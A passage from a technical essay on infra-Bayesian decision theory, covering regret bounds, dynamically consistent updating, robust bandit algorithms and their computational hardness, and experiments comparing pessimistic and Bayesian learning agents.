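The earlier bound on a Bayesian agent's regret carries over. Let $V_i$ be the best worst-case value that any policy achieves under hypothesis $i$. A policy's own worst-case value under $i$ can fall short of $V_i$ but never exceed it, and the agent's policy has the lowest weighted average shortfall of any policy. Call that average $\bar R$. The shortfall under any one hypothesis $j$ is then at most $\bar R / w_j$, so if the actual environment belongs to $K_j$,

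$$\text{true expected utility} \;\ge\; V_j - \frac{\bar R}{w_j}$$

With equal weights on the narrow and wide hypotheses, the hedged policy falls short by 4.75 under the narrow one and 15.25 under the wide one, an average of 10. If the narrow hypothesis holds, the bound guarantees the agent 67.5 − 10/0.5 = 47.5. The bound applies whenever the actual environment lies in a set with positive weight, even if the environment itself has none.

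Hutter's self-optimizing theorem has a counterpart too. If some policy's shortfall per step goes to zero under every hypothesis on a countable list, so does the agent's. As before, no policy can meet this condition if the list includes both arrangements of the two doors.

### Keeping to a plan after new evidence

Kosoy's first agent had to fix its whole policy in advance, because deciding again after each observation led to different choices. A variant of an example from Diffractor and Kosoy shows this conflict. The agent has one hypothesis, which contains two environments, Copy and Reverse. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails".

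| Coin | Agent says | Reward in Copy | Reward in Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| tails | tails | 1 | 0.5 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| heads | heads | 1 | 0.1 |
| heads | tails | 0 | 1 |

Judged before the coin lands, the best fixed plan is to say tails whichever side shows. It averages 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that shows would average 1 in Copy but 0.3 in Reverse.

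Suppose the coin lands heads. Heads had probability one half in both environments, so both remain possible after the agent updates each one separately by Bayes' rule. Saying heads now yields at least 0.1, while saying tails might yield nothing. The agent therefore says heads, which means it has switched to the plan whose worst case is 0.3. Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. The best random plan is to say heads 26% of the time when the coin shows heads, but after the separate updates the agent would do so 53% of the time.

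The plan accepted a reward of 0 in Copy after heads because it secured a reward of 1 there after tails. Updating the environments separately throws that second fact away. To keep it, split a policy's value in environment $Q$ at the observed history $h$:

$$V_Q^\pi = b_Q + Q(h)\,V_Q^\pi(h)$$

Here $Q(h)$ is the probability of what the agent has seen under environment $Q$, $V_Q^\pi(h)$ is the expected utility from there on, and $b_Q$ is what the plan would have contributed to expected utility in the branches that didn't happen. The infra-Bayesian update keeps $b_Q$ and $Q(h)$ for every environment in the set, and the agent maximises the worst case of the sum across the set.

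In the example, the tails branch contributed 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse. Saying tails after heads is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 in Reverse. Saying heads is worth 1 in Copy and 0.3 in Reverse. These values are the same as before the coin landed, so the agent keeps its plan.

Keeping $Q(h)$ without $b_Q$ would make matters worse. Suppose the observation had probability 0.5 in one environment and 0.01 in another. If rewards were similar and non-negative in both, the product of probability and reward would nearly always be smaller in the second, so the agent would plan for the environment that the evidence counts against. Adding $b_Q$ corrects this, because most of that environment's expected reward comes from other branches.

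The same method corrects the value of the bet on Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which was $10 under the robust Bellman equation. After the agent learns that the ball isn't green, the unnormalised weight on red is still one third, however many blue balls there are. The bet is therefore still worth $30, so the agent won't sell it for $11.

Gilboa and Schmeidler had published this way of updating in 1993. Its disadvantage compared with Bayes' rule is that the agent can't update its beliefs before settling its utilities, because $b_Q$ depends on those utilities and on what the agent would have done in branches that never occurred.

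A reader of the 2020 post asked why an agent that has seen heads should care what its earlier self thought about the tails branch. Kosoy replied that one could ask a Bayesian the same question, since nothing forces a person's new beliefs to follow from their old prior. The best reason for consistency is that learning guarantees apply to a policy as evaluated from the start, so an agent that departs from the policy loses the guarantee.

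### Environments that predict the agent

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A second box always holds $1,000. The closed box's contents depend on the agent's policy, and an ordinary environment can't respond directly to a policy.

Diffractor and Vanessa represent the predictor with two ordinary environments, one with a full box and one with an empty box, and add an imaginary rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if its choice contradicts the prediction. An environment with a wrong prediction is therefore never the worst case. Taking one box is then worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one. With infinite rewards, this method works only for policies that don't randomise. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb's introduction,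 which the theory's founders now recommend, works through several such problems in which the infra-Bayesian agent does well and causal or evidential decision theory fails.

### The robust bandit game

How fast can an agent learn which hypothesis holds? Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study this in a repeated game. An adversary first fixes a true hypothesis from a list that the agent knows. The hypothesis assigns each action a credal set of outcome distributions. Then, in each of $T$ rounds:

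1. The agent picks an action.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that action.
3. The agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution.
4. The agent receives a reward that depends in a known way on the action and the outcome.

Let $V^*$ be the worst-case value of the best action under the true hypothesis. Regret is then

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

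Regret compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it. In the three-action game with a true limit of 0.4 on C, $V^*$ is 48.5, which the hedged action guarantees. An agent that always plays steady has a regret of 8.5 per round whatever the adversary does. This regret gives the agent a reason to find out the limit, whereas the maximin agent in the hundred-round game preferred not to learn anything.

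*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the game with a city's traffic lights. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and another road crosses both routes. The average number of leisure trips is an unknown constant, which the agent can learn. The split between beach and cinema trips depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves, and no hypothesis restricts it.

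A light that is red for 30 seconds and green for 30 makes drivers wait 7.5 seconds on average, and one that is red for 60 seconds and green for 30 makes them wait 20. If the beach road has the first light and the cinema road the second, the worst case is that everyone goes to the cinema. The agent has to find settings that keep the total wait low however the residents divide, including the wait on the crossing road.

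Standard methods don't fit this problem. Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that a setting's average result stays the same from day to day. Algorithms for adversarial bandits drop that assumption, but with infinitely many settings they need the reward to vary regularly with the setting. It may not do so here, because drivers may change route abruptly when a red light exceeds a certain length.

### Regret bounds

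Kosoy proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad class of hypotheses that includes the traffic example. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero. In some games where the best action is better than the alternatives by a clear margin, regret grows only logarithmically.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to almost any kind of hypothesis and outcome. In each round, their algorithm forecasts what the adversary will do, using a method that imitates a prediction market. It then picks action probabilities that keep regret low under the hypotheses that nearly allow this forecast. If the true hypothesis isn't one of these, the forecast must be wrong about some of the actions taken, and the algorithm will use the outcomes to correct it.

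A forecast fits a hypothesis if the hypothesis allows it, even if the hypothesis also allows many other forecasts. For example, a forecast that C has a probability of 0.1 fits the hypothesis that C's probability lies between 0.05 and 0.4. Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret differ, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret of order $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1.

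For the class in the 2024 thesis, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the class instead of its square. With 20 unknown parameters, that factor falls from 400 to 20. They also treat robust Markov decision processes in which the agent learns by acting in the real environment, with the sets of transition probabilities unknown. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, regret is at most of order

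$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound was of order $H^2 (SAT^2)^{1/3}$. Over a million episodes, the factor that depends on $T$ falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The new bound grows faster with the number of states, however, so it is better only when there are enough episodes.

### What an agent can compute

A regret bound limits how much an agent loses while learning, but not how much it computes between rounds. Neither the 2024 bound nor the 2025 one came with a limit on computing time, though researchers implemented and tested an infra-Bayesian agent in 2026. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak gave the first limit on computing time, for a *linear* case. Actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, both possibly of many dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both action and outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking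 the action to the average outcome, and the adversary may use any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies them. The set of solutions must also not be too close to tangent to the outcome ball.

Their simpler algorithm keeps a region of action-outcome pairs that it treats as possible. The region starts very small and grows as the adversary shows what it can do. The algorithm works in blocks of $n$ rounds:

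1. For each action, find the worst average outcome inside the region. Choose the action whose worst outcome is best, or any action that has no outcome in the region yet.
2. Play that action $n$ times and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

Because the region leaves out anything the adversary hasn't yet revealed, the agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst case within that hypothesis. In a block that doesn't enlarge the region, the agent gets roughly what it expected or better, and its regret is at most about $\sqrt{n}$. In a block that does, its regret may be as high as about $n$, but each enlargement increases the region's volume by a constant factor, so this happens only about $\log n$ times. The total regret is about $n \log n + T/\sqrt{n}$, which is of order $T^{2/3}$ when $n = T^{2/3}$.

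The better algorithm counts outcomes outside the region as possible, but with a penalty of a fixed number $\lambda$ times a measure of how far outside they lie. It ends a block as soon as the average outcome so far has strayed too far for the number of rounds played. A block of length $n$ then adds about $\lambda + n/\lambda$ to the regret. There are about $\log T$ blocks, so setting $\lambda = \sqrt{T}$ gives a total regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with this improvement. No algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which $\sqrt{T}$ is the known limit.

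Choosing the action is the hardest step because the agent must find the action that maximises a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a quadratic problem with a fixed number of constraints. A known method solves this problem in polynomial time.

Small changes to this case make learning *NP-hard*, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows of such a method. These changes include replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list), letting the actions form a general polytope (a solid with flat faces), and making the equations slightly more complicated. Each makes finding the best action hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct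 a case where finding the best action is easy for such an agent but learning is still hard.

These results are about whole classes of problems, and individual problems in a class can be easy. The three-action game has a finite list of outcomes, but an agent can use Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, because the list of actions is short. The traffic example isn't linear, since waiting times aren't a linear function of the light settings, so nobody has yet shown that an agent can learn it efficiently.

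### Whether the agent is too pessimistic

A reader of the 2020 post objected that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, and that he doesn't choose his policies based on how they perform in that case. Soares had similarly complained that a maximin agent stays defensive however well things go. Kosoy answers that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses, some of which put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that such a limit holds and plan accordingly, assuming the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

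The reply is sound as long as the designer sorts the unknowns correctly. Suppose the agent bets on coin flips. Under one hypothesis, an adversary picks the coin's bias once, at the start. Under a second, the adversary picks a new bias for every flip. The agent can learn to bet well from past flips only in the first case. If the designer includes only the second hypothesis, the agent will never learn to exploit a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If the designer includes both, a good policy is to place some bets and stop if they keep losing.

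The agent may also never observe enough to learn the whole true hypothesis. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) considers a learner that predicts what a car can do next. Physics and the car's design set limits, such as how fast it can accelerate, and the driver may do anything within those limits. If the driver never brakes hard, the learner can't discover how hard the car can brake. The learner therefore doesn't have to recover the full set of possible outcomes. It predicts a set of outcomes, and the prediction is correct if it includes what actually happens and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out.

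Under this standard, the number of mistakes over $N$ predictions must either stay bounded, grow like $\sqrt{N}$, or grow in proportion to $N$, up to logarithmic factors, depending on the class of hypotheses. Learning can be much slower when hypotheses leave some outcomes open. Suppose there are 1,000 situations, and in exactly one of them the outcome must be 1, while in the others it may be 0 or 1. A learner that predicts "0 or 1" in the special situation is wrong but never finds out. It does better to predict 1 in each situation until it sees a 0 there, but it can then make 999 mistakes. With 1,000 ordinary hypotheses, each fixing a single outcome for every situation, about 10 mistakes are enough.

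### What must still be true

Infra-Bayesianism can still be misspecified, because some hypothesis has to contain the actual environment, but this requirement is much easier to meet. The Bayesian agent with the slot machine had two hypotheses, payout rates of 0.05 and 0.8, and when the true rate was 0.5 it became certain of 0.8. Suppose its hypotheses are instead three ranges, from 0 to 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 1, and the rate can vary from pull to pull within the true range. The middle range contains 0.5, and its worst case for the risky arm is 0.4. The safe arm's 0.6 is therefore the best worst case, and an agent with low regret will earn about that much.

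Wide ranges weaken the guarantee. If the risky arm yields reward at a steady rate of 0.68, the guarantee is still only 0.6. At the extreme, a designer can add a hypothesis that contains every possible environment. That hypothesis is certain to be true, but it guarantees only what the agent could secure no matter which environment it faces, which may be nothing. The agent gains only if a more informative hypothesis is also true.

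Even an informative hypothesis can be false for trivial reasons. For example, the claim that every other bit is 0 is false if even one of a million such bits is 1. The designer can allow for this by requiring only that those bits be 0 with a probability of at least 0.99. Kosoy suggests a similar allowance for noise in a system that offers users emojis, since people occasionally pick one that makes no sense in context.

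### A weaker benchmark

Kosoy concedes that these guarantees require a weaker notion of regret. When the true limit on C is 0.4, the benchmark is 48.5 per round. If the adversary keeps C at 0.05, hedged earns 65.1 and its regret is negative, although bold would have earned 71.3.

The benchmark is stronger than this example suggests, because an environment can satisfy several hypotheses at once. If C's probability never exceeds 0.1, both the narrow and the wide hypotheses from earlier are true. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis must then earn about 67.5 per round, the narrow hypothesis's worst-case value, not just the wide one's 40. Appel and Kosoy conclude that such an agent exploits an environment that isn't hostile, to the extent that the agent's hypotheses describe how it isn't hostile.

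A designer might still prefer to measure regret against the best policy in hindsight. With a short list of actions, Exp3 achieves low regret against the best single action in hindsight, so the weaker benchmark has no advantage in the three-action game. For robust Markov decision processes, low regret against the stronger benchmark can be impossible. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of these processes in which every learner's regret in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

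## Bayesian and worst-case agents tested side by side

Two agents with similar regret bounds can perform very differently on a task. In 2026 researchers built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and compared it with Bayesian agents on two-armed slot machines. As a check, they first gave it nothing to be pessimistic about, and its choices matched the Bayesian agent's exactly. They then tried two machines on which the agents could choose differently.

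### The trap bandit

One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better-paying arm occasionally loses 1,000.

Every agent starts with even odds on which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent calculates each arm's value in both kinds of world, without assigning them probabilities, and judges the arm by the lower value. It therefore uses maximin for the risk and Bayesian reasoning for everything else.

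| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, believes 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, believes 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
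| 1% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, believes 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit a run of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of the big loss each time the agent pulls the trap arm. In a risky world, that arm averages 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull and the other averages 0.3, so each pull of the trap arm adds 9.6 to the regret in the table, whether or not the big loss occurs. In a safe world, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4.

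A median of 9.6 therefore means one pull of the trap arm, and a median of 39.6 means 99 pulls of the poorer arm. The infra-Bayesian agent behaves the same way in both kinds of world. It typically pulls the better-paying arm once, identifies it, and then avoids it. In a bad run, early luck makes the trap arm look like the poorer arm, so the agent pulls it fifteen times or more, which accounts for the 144.

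A Bayesian agent that thinks only 1% of worlds are risky values the better-paying arm at 0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6, so it keeps pulling that arm. The first loss of 1,000 proves that the world is risky, and the agent switches. The chance of at least one such loss in 100 pulls is about 63%, close to the 65% in the table. In most of the other runs, the agent gets no warning and pulls the trap arm nearly every time, for a regret of up to 960. Thompson sampling barely helps because an agent with this belief samples a risky world only about once in 100 draws.

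### What the insurance costs

In a typical safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent loses 39.2 more than the Bayesian agent that expects safety, but in a typical risky world it loses 600 less. If we treat these medians as averages, the infra-Bayesian agent does better on average when more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

The experiment makes ordinary Bayesian reasoning look more fragile than it is, though. A Bayesian agent that considers only the next reward prefers the better-paying arm only while it puts the probability of a risky world below 4%, since 0.7 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.3. An agent that started at 10% would have been about as careful as one that started at 99%. The disaster in the table required a belief that was both wrong by a factor of about a hundred and below 4%. A designer who knows that a loss of 1,000 is possible, but has no idea how likely it is, could reasonably choose 10% and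 get nearly the same protection while giving up nearly the same amount of reward.

The comparison also favors the infra-Bayesian agent, because only the Bayesian agents are ever given a false assumption. The infra-Bayesian agent's list always includes risky worlds. If the designer had left them out, it would have pulled the trap arm too, as the maximin agent did when its list lacked environment C.

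### The interval bandit

On the second machine, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism sets new probabilities before every pull, so past results may not help predict the next one.

The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per pull. Its regret is largest when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, where it loses 0.3 per pull compared with arm 1. Each Bayesian agent is certain that the probabilities lie at one particular corner of the allowed range. An agent certain of 0.7 and 0.4 always pulls arm 1, so if the probabilities are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per pull compared with arm 2.

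This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents, because few designers would choose such a prior. A uniform prior over the allowed range gives the arms average payoffs of 0.5 and 0.6, so a Bayesian with that prior pulls arm 2 as well, as the researchers point out. They argue, correctly, that the intervals alone don't determine what a Bayesian will do. But arm 1 is better in only about 28% of the allowed range, so a prior has to favour that part fairly heavily to change the choice. The simulated curves also come from a single run for each agent.

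Other designs would beat the infra-Bayesian agent here. An agent that randomises to minimise its largest expected regret would pull arm 2 with probability 5/8, and its expected regret would never exceed 0.19 per pull. Over a long run, Exp3 does better still, because it gets about as much reward per pull as the better arm in hindsight, which means at least about 0.4.

The infra-Bayesian agent will stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 gives higher rewards for a thousand pulls in a row. The researchers defend this by arguing that a hostile mechanism could make arm 1 attractive and then lower its rewards. That is a good reason not to trust arm 1 completely, but Exp3 also handles this trick, and it can still benefit from arm 1 when there is no trick.

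### Training caution into a network

In both bandits, the programmers wrote the worst-case rule into the agent. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, had earlier tried to teach neural networks caution through experience. They started from *meta-training*, in which a network with a memory trains on many randomly drawn tasks. The network that gets the most reward on average behaves like a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of training tasks. They changed the training experience to produce networks that behave differently from this Bayesian.

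Their first change produced aversion to *risk*, meaning uncertainty with known probabilities. During training, the simulator used the network's own value estimates against it. If an action leads to outcome $o$ with probability $T(o)$, and the network values that outcome at $V(o)$, the simulator drew outcomes with probabilities proportional to

$$T(o)\,e^{\beta V(o)}$$

A negative $\beta$ makes outcomes to which the network assigns high values less likely. Nature shifts the probabilities in the same way in robust control, with $\beta = -1/\lambda$. The network learns the average payoff under the shifted probabilities, which is roughly the true mean plus $\beta$ times the variance. Unlike robust control, it doesn't add back the penalty for shifting the probabilities, so for small shifts its variance correction is twice as large.

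In the test, networks chose between two urns of ten marbles. Green marbles pay 1, red ones cost 1 and white ones pay nothing. One urn held only white marbles, and the other held each of the 66 possible mixtures in turn. Networks trained with $\beta = -1$ usually took the white urn, even when the other had a higher average payoff. Under the exact formula, an agent with this $\beta$ should take the mixed urn only if it holds more than about seven green marbles for each red one. Raising $\beta$ made the networks less risk-averse, and at $\beta = 0$ they were close to risk-neutral.

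Grau-Moya and colleagues needed two layers of networks to produce aversion to ambiguity, another name for Knightian uncertainty. They first trained 20 networks separately on urns of red, green and white marbles. The networks' estimates were similar for familiar urns and differed for unfamiliar ones. The researchers then trained a top network whose only inputs were the average and spread of the 20 estimates. Its training also included blue marbles, which the first 20 networks had not been trained on.

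When blue marbles had a reward of −1 in training, the top network avoided urns with yellow marbles, a colour no network had seen, and it avoided an urn more strongly the more yellow marbles it held. When blue marbles had a high reward in training, the network sought out yellow ones. By choosing the reward for blue, the designer had taught the network whether unfamiliar things tend to be good or bad.

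The same method worked in a small grid world where the agent collected marbles for 80 steps. The agent with bad experience of novelty picked up fewer marbles of a new colour. It also picked up slightly fewer green ones, which were known to be good, because it had more marbles to steer around. Grau-Moya and colleagues measured how cautious their agents became but did not test whether the caution improved their performance.

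### Pessimism over many steps

A slot machine has no later states to reach, so pessimism about an arm only affects that arm. In a task with many steps, pessimism about an uncertain action can also keep the agent from reaching the states beyond it. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares agents in two such tasks, with 100 runs of each.

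The agents keep a Bayesian posterior over the transition probabilities. To evaluate an action, they use a quantile of the posterior instead of the average. At a quantile of 0.1, the agent assigns the next state a value that the true value has a 90% chance of exceeding under its posterior. A quantile of 0.5 is the median and involves little pessimism.

The first task, RiverSwim, is a chain of states with a tiny reward of 0.005 near the start and a much larger one at the far end. On a chain of six states, the agent with a quantile of 0.1 stayed near the start and had the highest regret of the fixed-quantile agents. On a chain of ten, the 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 agents all stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time. Since the 0.5 agent failed too, pessimism alone can't explain the failures. Unlike a full Bayesian agent, none of these agents counts what it might learn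 as part of an action's value.

In the second task, a version of the grid puzzle FrozenLake, a shortcut to the goal drops the agent into a hole 70% or 90% of the time. The fixed-quantile agents had lower regret than Thompson sampling, which sometimes draws a model in which the shortcut looks safe. The 0.3 agent generally beat the less pessimistic 0.5 agent, but the 0.1 agent, the most pessimistic of the three, could do worse than the 0.3 agent.

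Song and colleagues propose starting with a low quantile and raising it over time, especially for actions the agent has rarely tried. An agent using this schedule had lower regret than Thompson sampling in both tasks. The schedule makes sense when early mistakes are serious but recoverable. In FrozenLake, an agent that falls into a hole gets out with probability 0.2 per step, so a fall delays it by about five steps. In the trap bandit, the agent loses 1,000 and then keeps playing. Neither task contains a permanent trap, so these results can't show whether raising the quantile over time is safe where such traps exist.

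How pessimistic an agent should be also depends on how far the real environment differs from the one it planned for. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) tests this with a gambler who plans for one chance of success and then plays with different chances, from 0.2 to 0.8. Larger allowances for error helped when the actual chance was 0.6 or lower but could reduce performance when it was higher. A medium allowance did reasonably well across the range.

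A cautious agent can sometimes do better without weakening its worst-case guarantee. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that several policies can share the best worst case and still differ in milder conditions. Suppose the three-action game had a fourth action with payoffs of 60 in A, 50 in B and 40 in C. A maximin agent would be indifferent between this action and steady, though the new one is never worse and usually better. The paper proposes choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, one that no other policy dominates. This doesn't lower the worst-case payoff, but it wouldn't have helped in the trap bandit, where only one arm has the best worst case.

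### Learning from recorded data

The largest comparison of this kind concerns *offline* learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions until training ends. Most offline methods are pessimistic about actions that the recordings don't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Bayesian alternative called NEUBAY. NEUBAY fits 100 models to the recordings and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them, so that the agent can adapt during the test to whichever model seems right.

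The first test uses another slot machine, this one with two arms. The recorded data cover only one arm, which pays half the time, and the agent then has 100 pulls. A pessimistic agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty never pulls the other arm. The Bayesian agent tries it briefly, losing a little if it is worse and gaining a lot if it is better. This reverses the result from the trap bandit because the stakes are different. Here, the worst an unknown arm can do is pay nothing, so trying it loses at most 0.5 per pull on average.

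NEUBAY was then tested on 33 datasets recorded from simulated robots. On the usual scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the main set of 12 running and hopping tasks, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. In mazes it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best competing method that also learns a model. It had the highest average score on seven of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin.

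These methods differ in many ways besides how they handle uncertainty. A cleaner comparison is between NEUBAY and a version of it that subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever its models disagree. The average scores below exclude the hand and maze tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Penalty | Running and hopping, D4RL | Running and hopping, NeoRL | Robotic hand | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
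| none | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

A small penalty makes almost no difference in the first column, while a large one lowers scores substantially in every column. The table is somewhat biased against penalties, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings without one. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On one set of hopping data, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

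The content of the recordings seems to matter most. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour and on 5 of 7 with decent behaviour and moderate variety. On datasets of decent but narrow behaviour, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. When the recordings show a good way of doing the task, an agent loses little by staying close to them. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

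In large tasks, an agent may also fail to follow the rule its designer chose, as happened with some of the agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained to minimise regret. NEUBAY plans by simulating hundreds of steps ahead, and stops when its models disagree more than they ever do on the recordings. When Ni and colleagues made it stop at the 90th percentile of that disagreement instead, its average on the main set fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because it began to overestimate its future reward severely. None of the penalties caused as large a drop on those tasks. On a two-armed slot machine, an agent can calculate the value of each arm almost exactly, so such errors don't arise.
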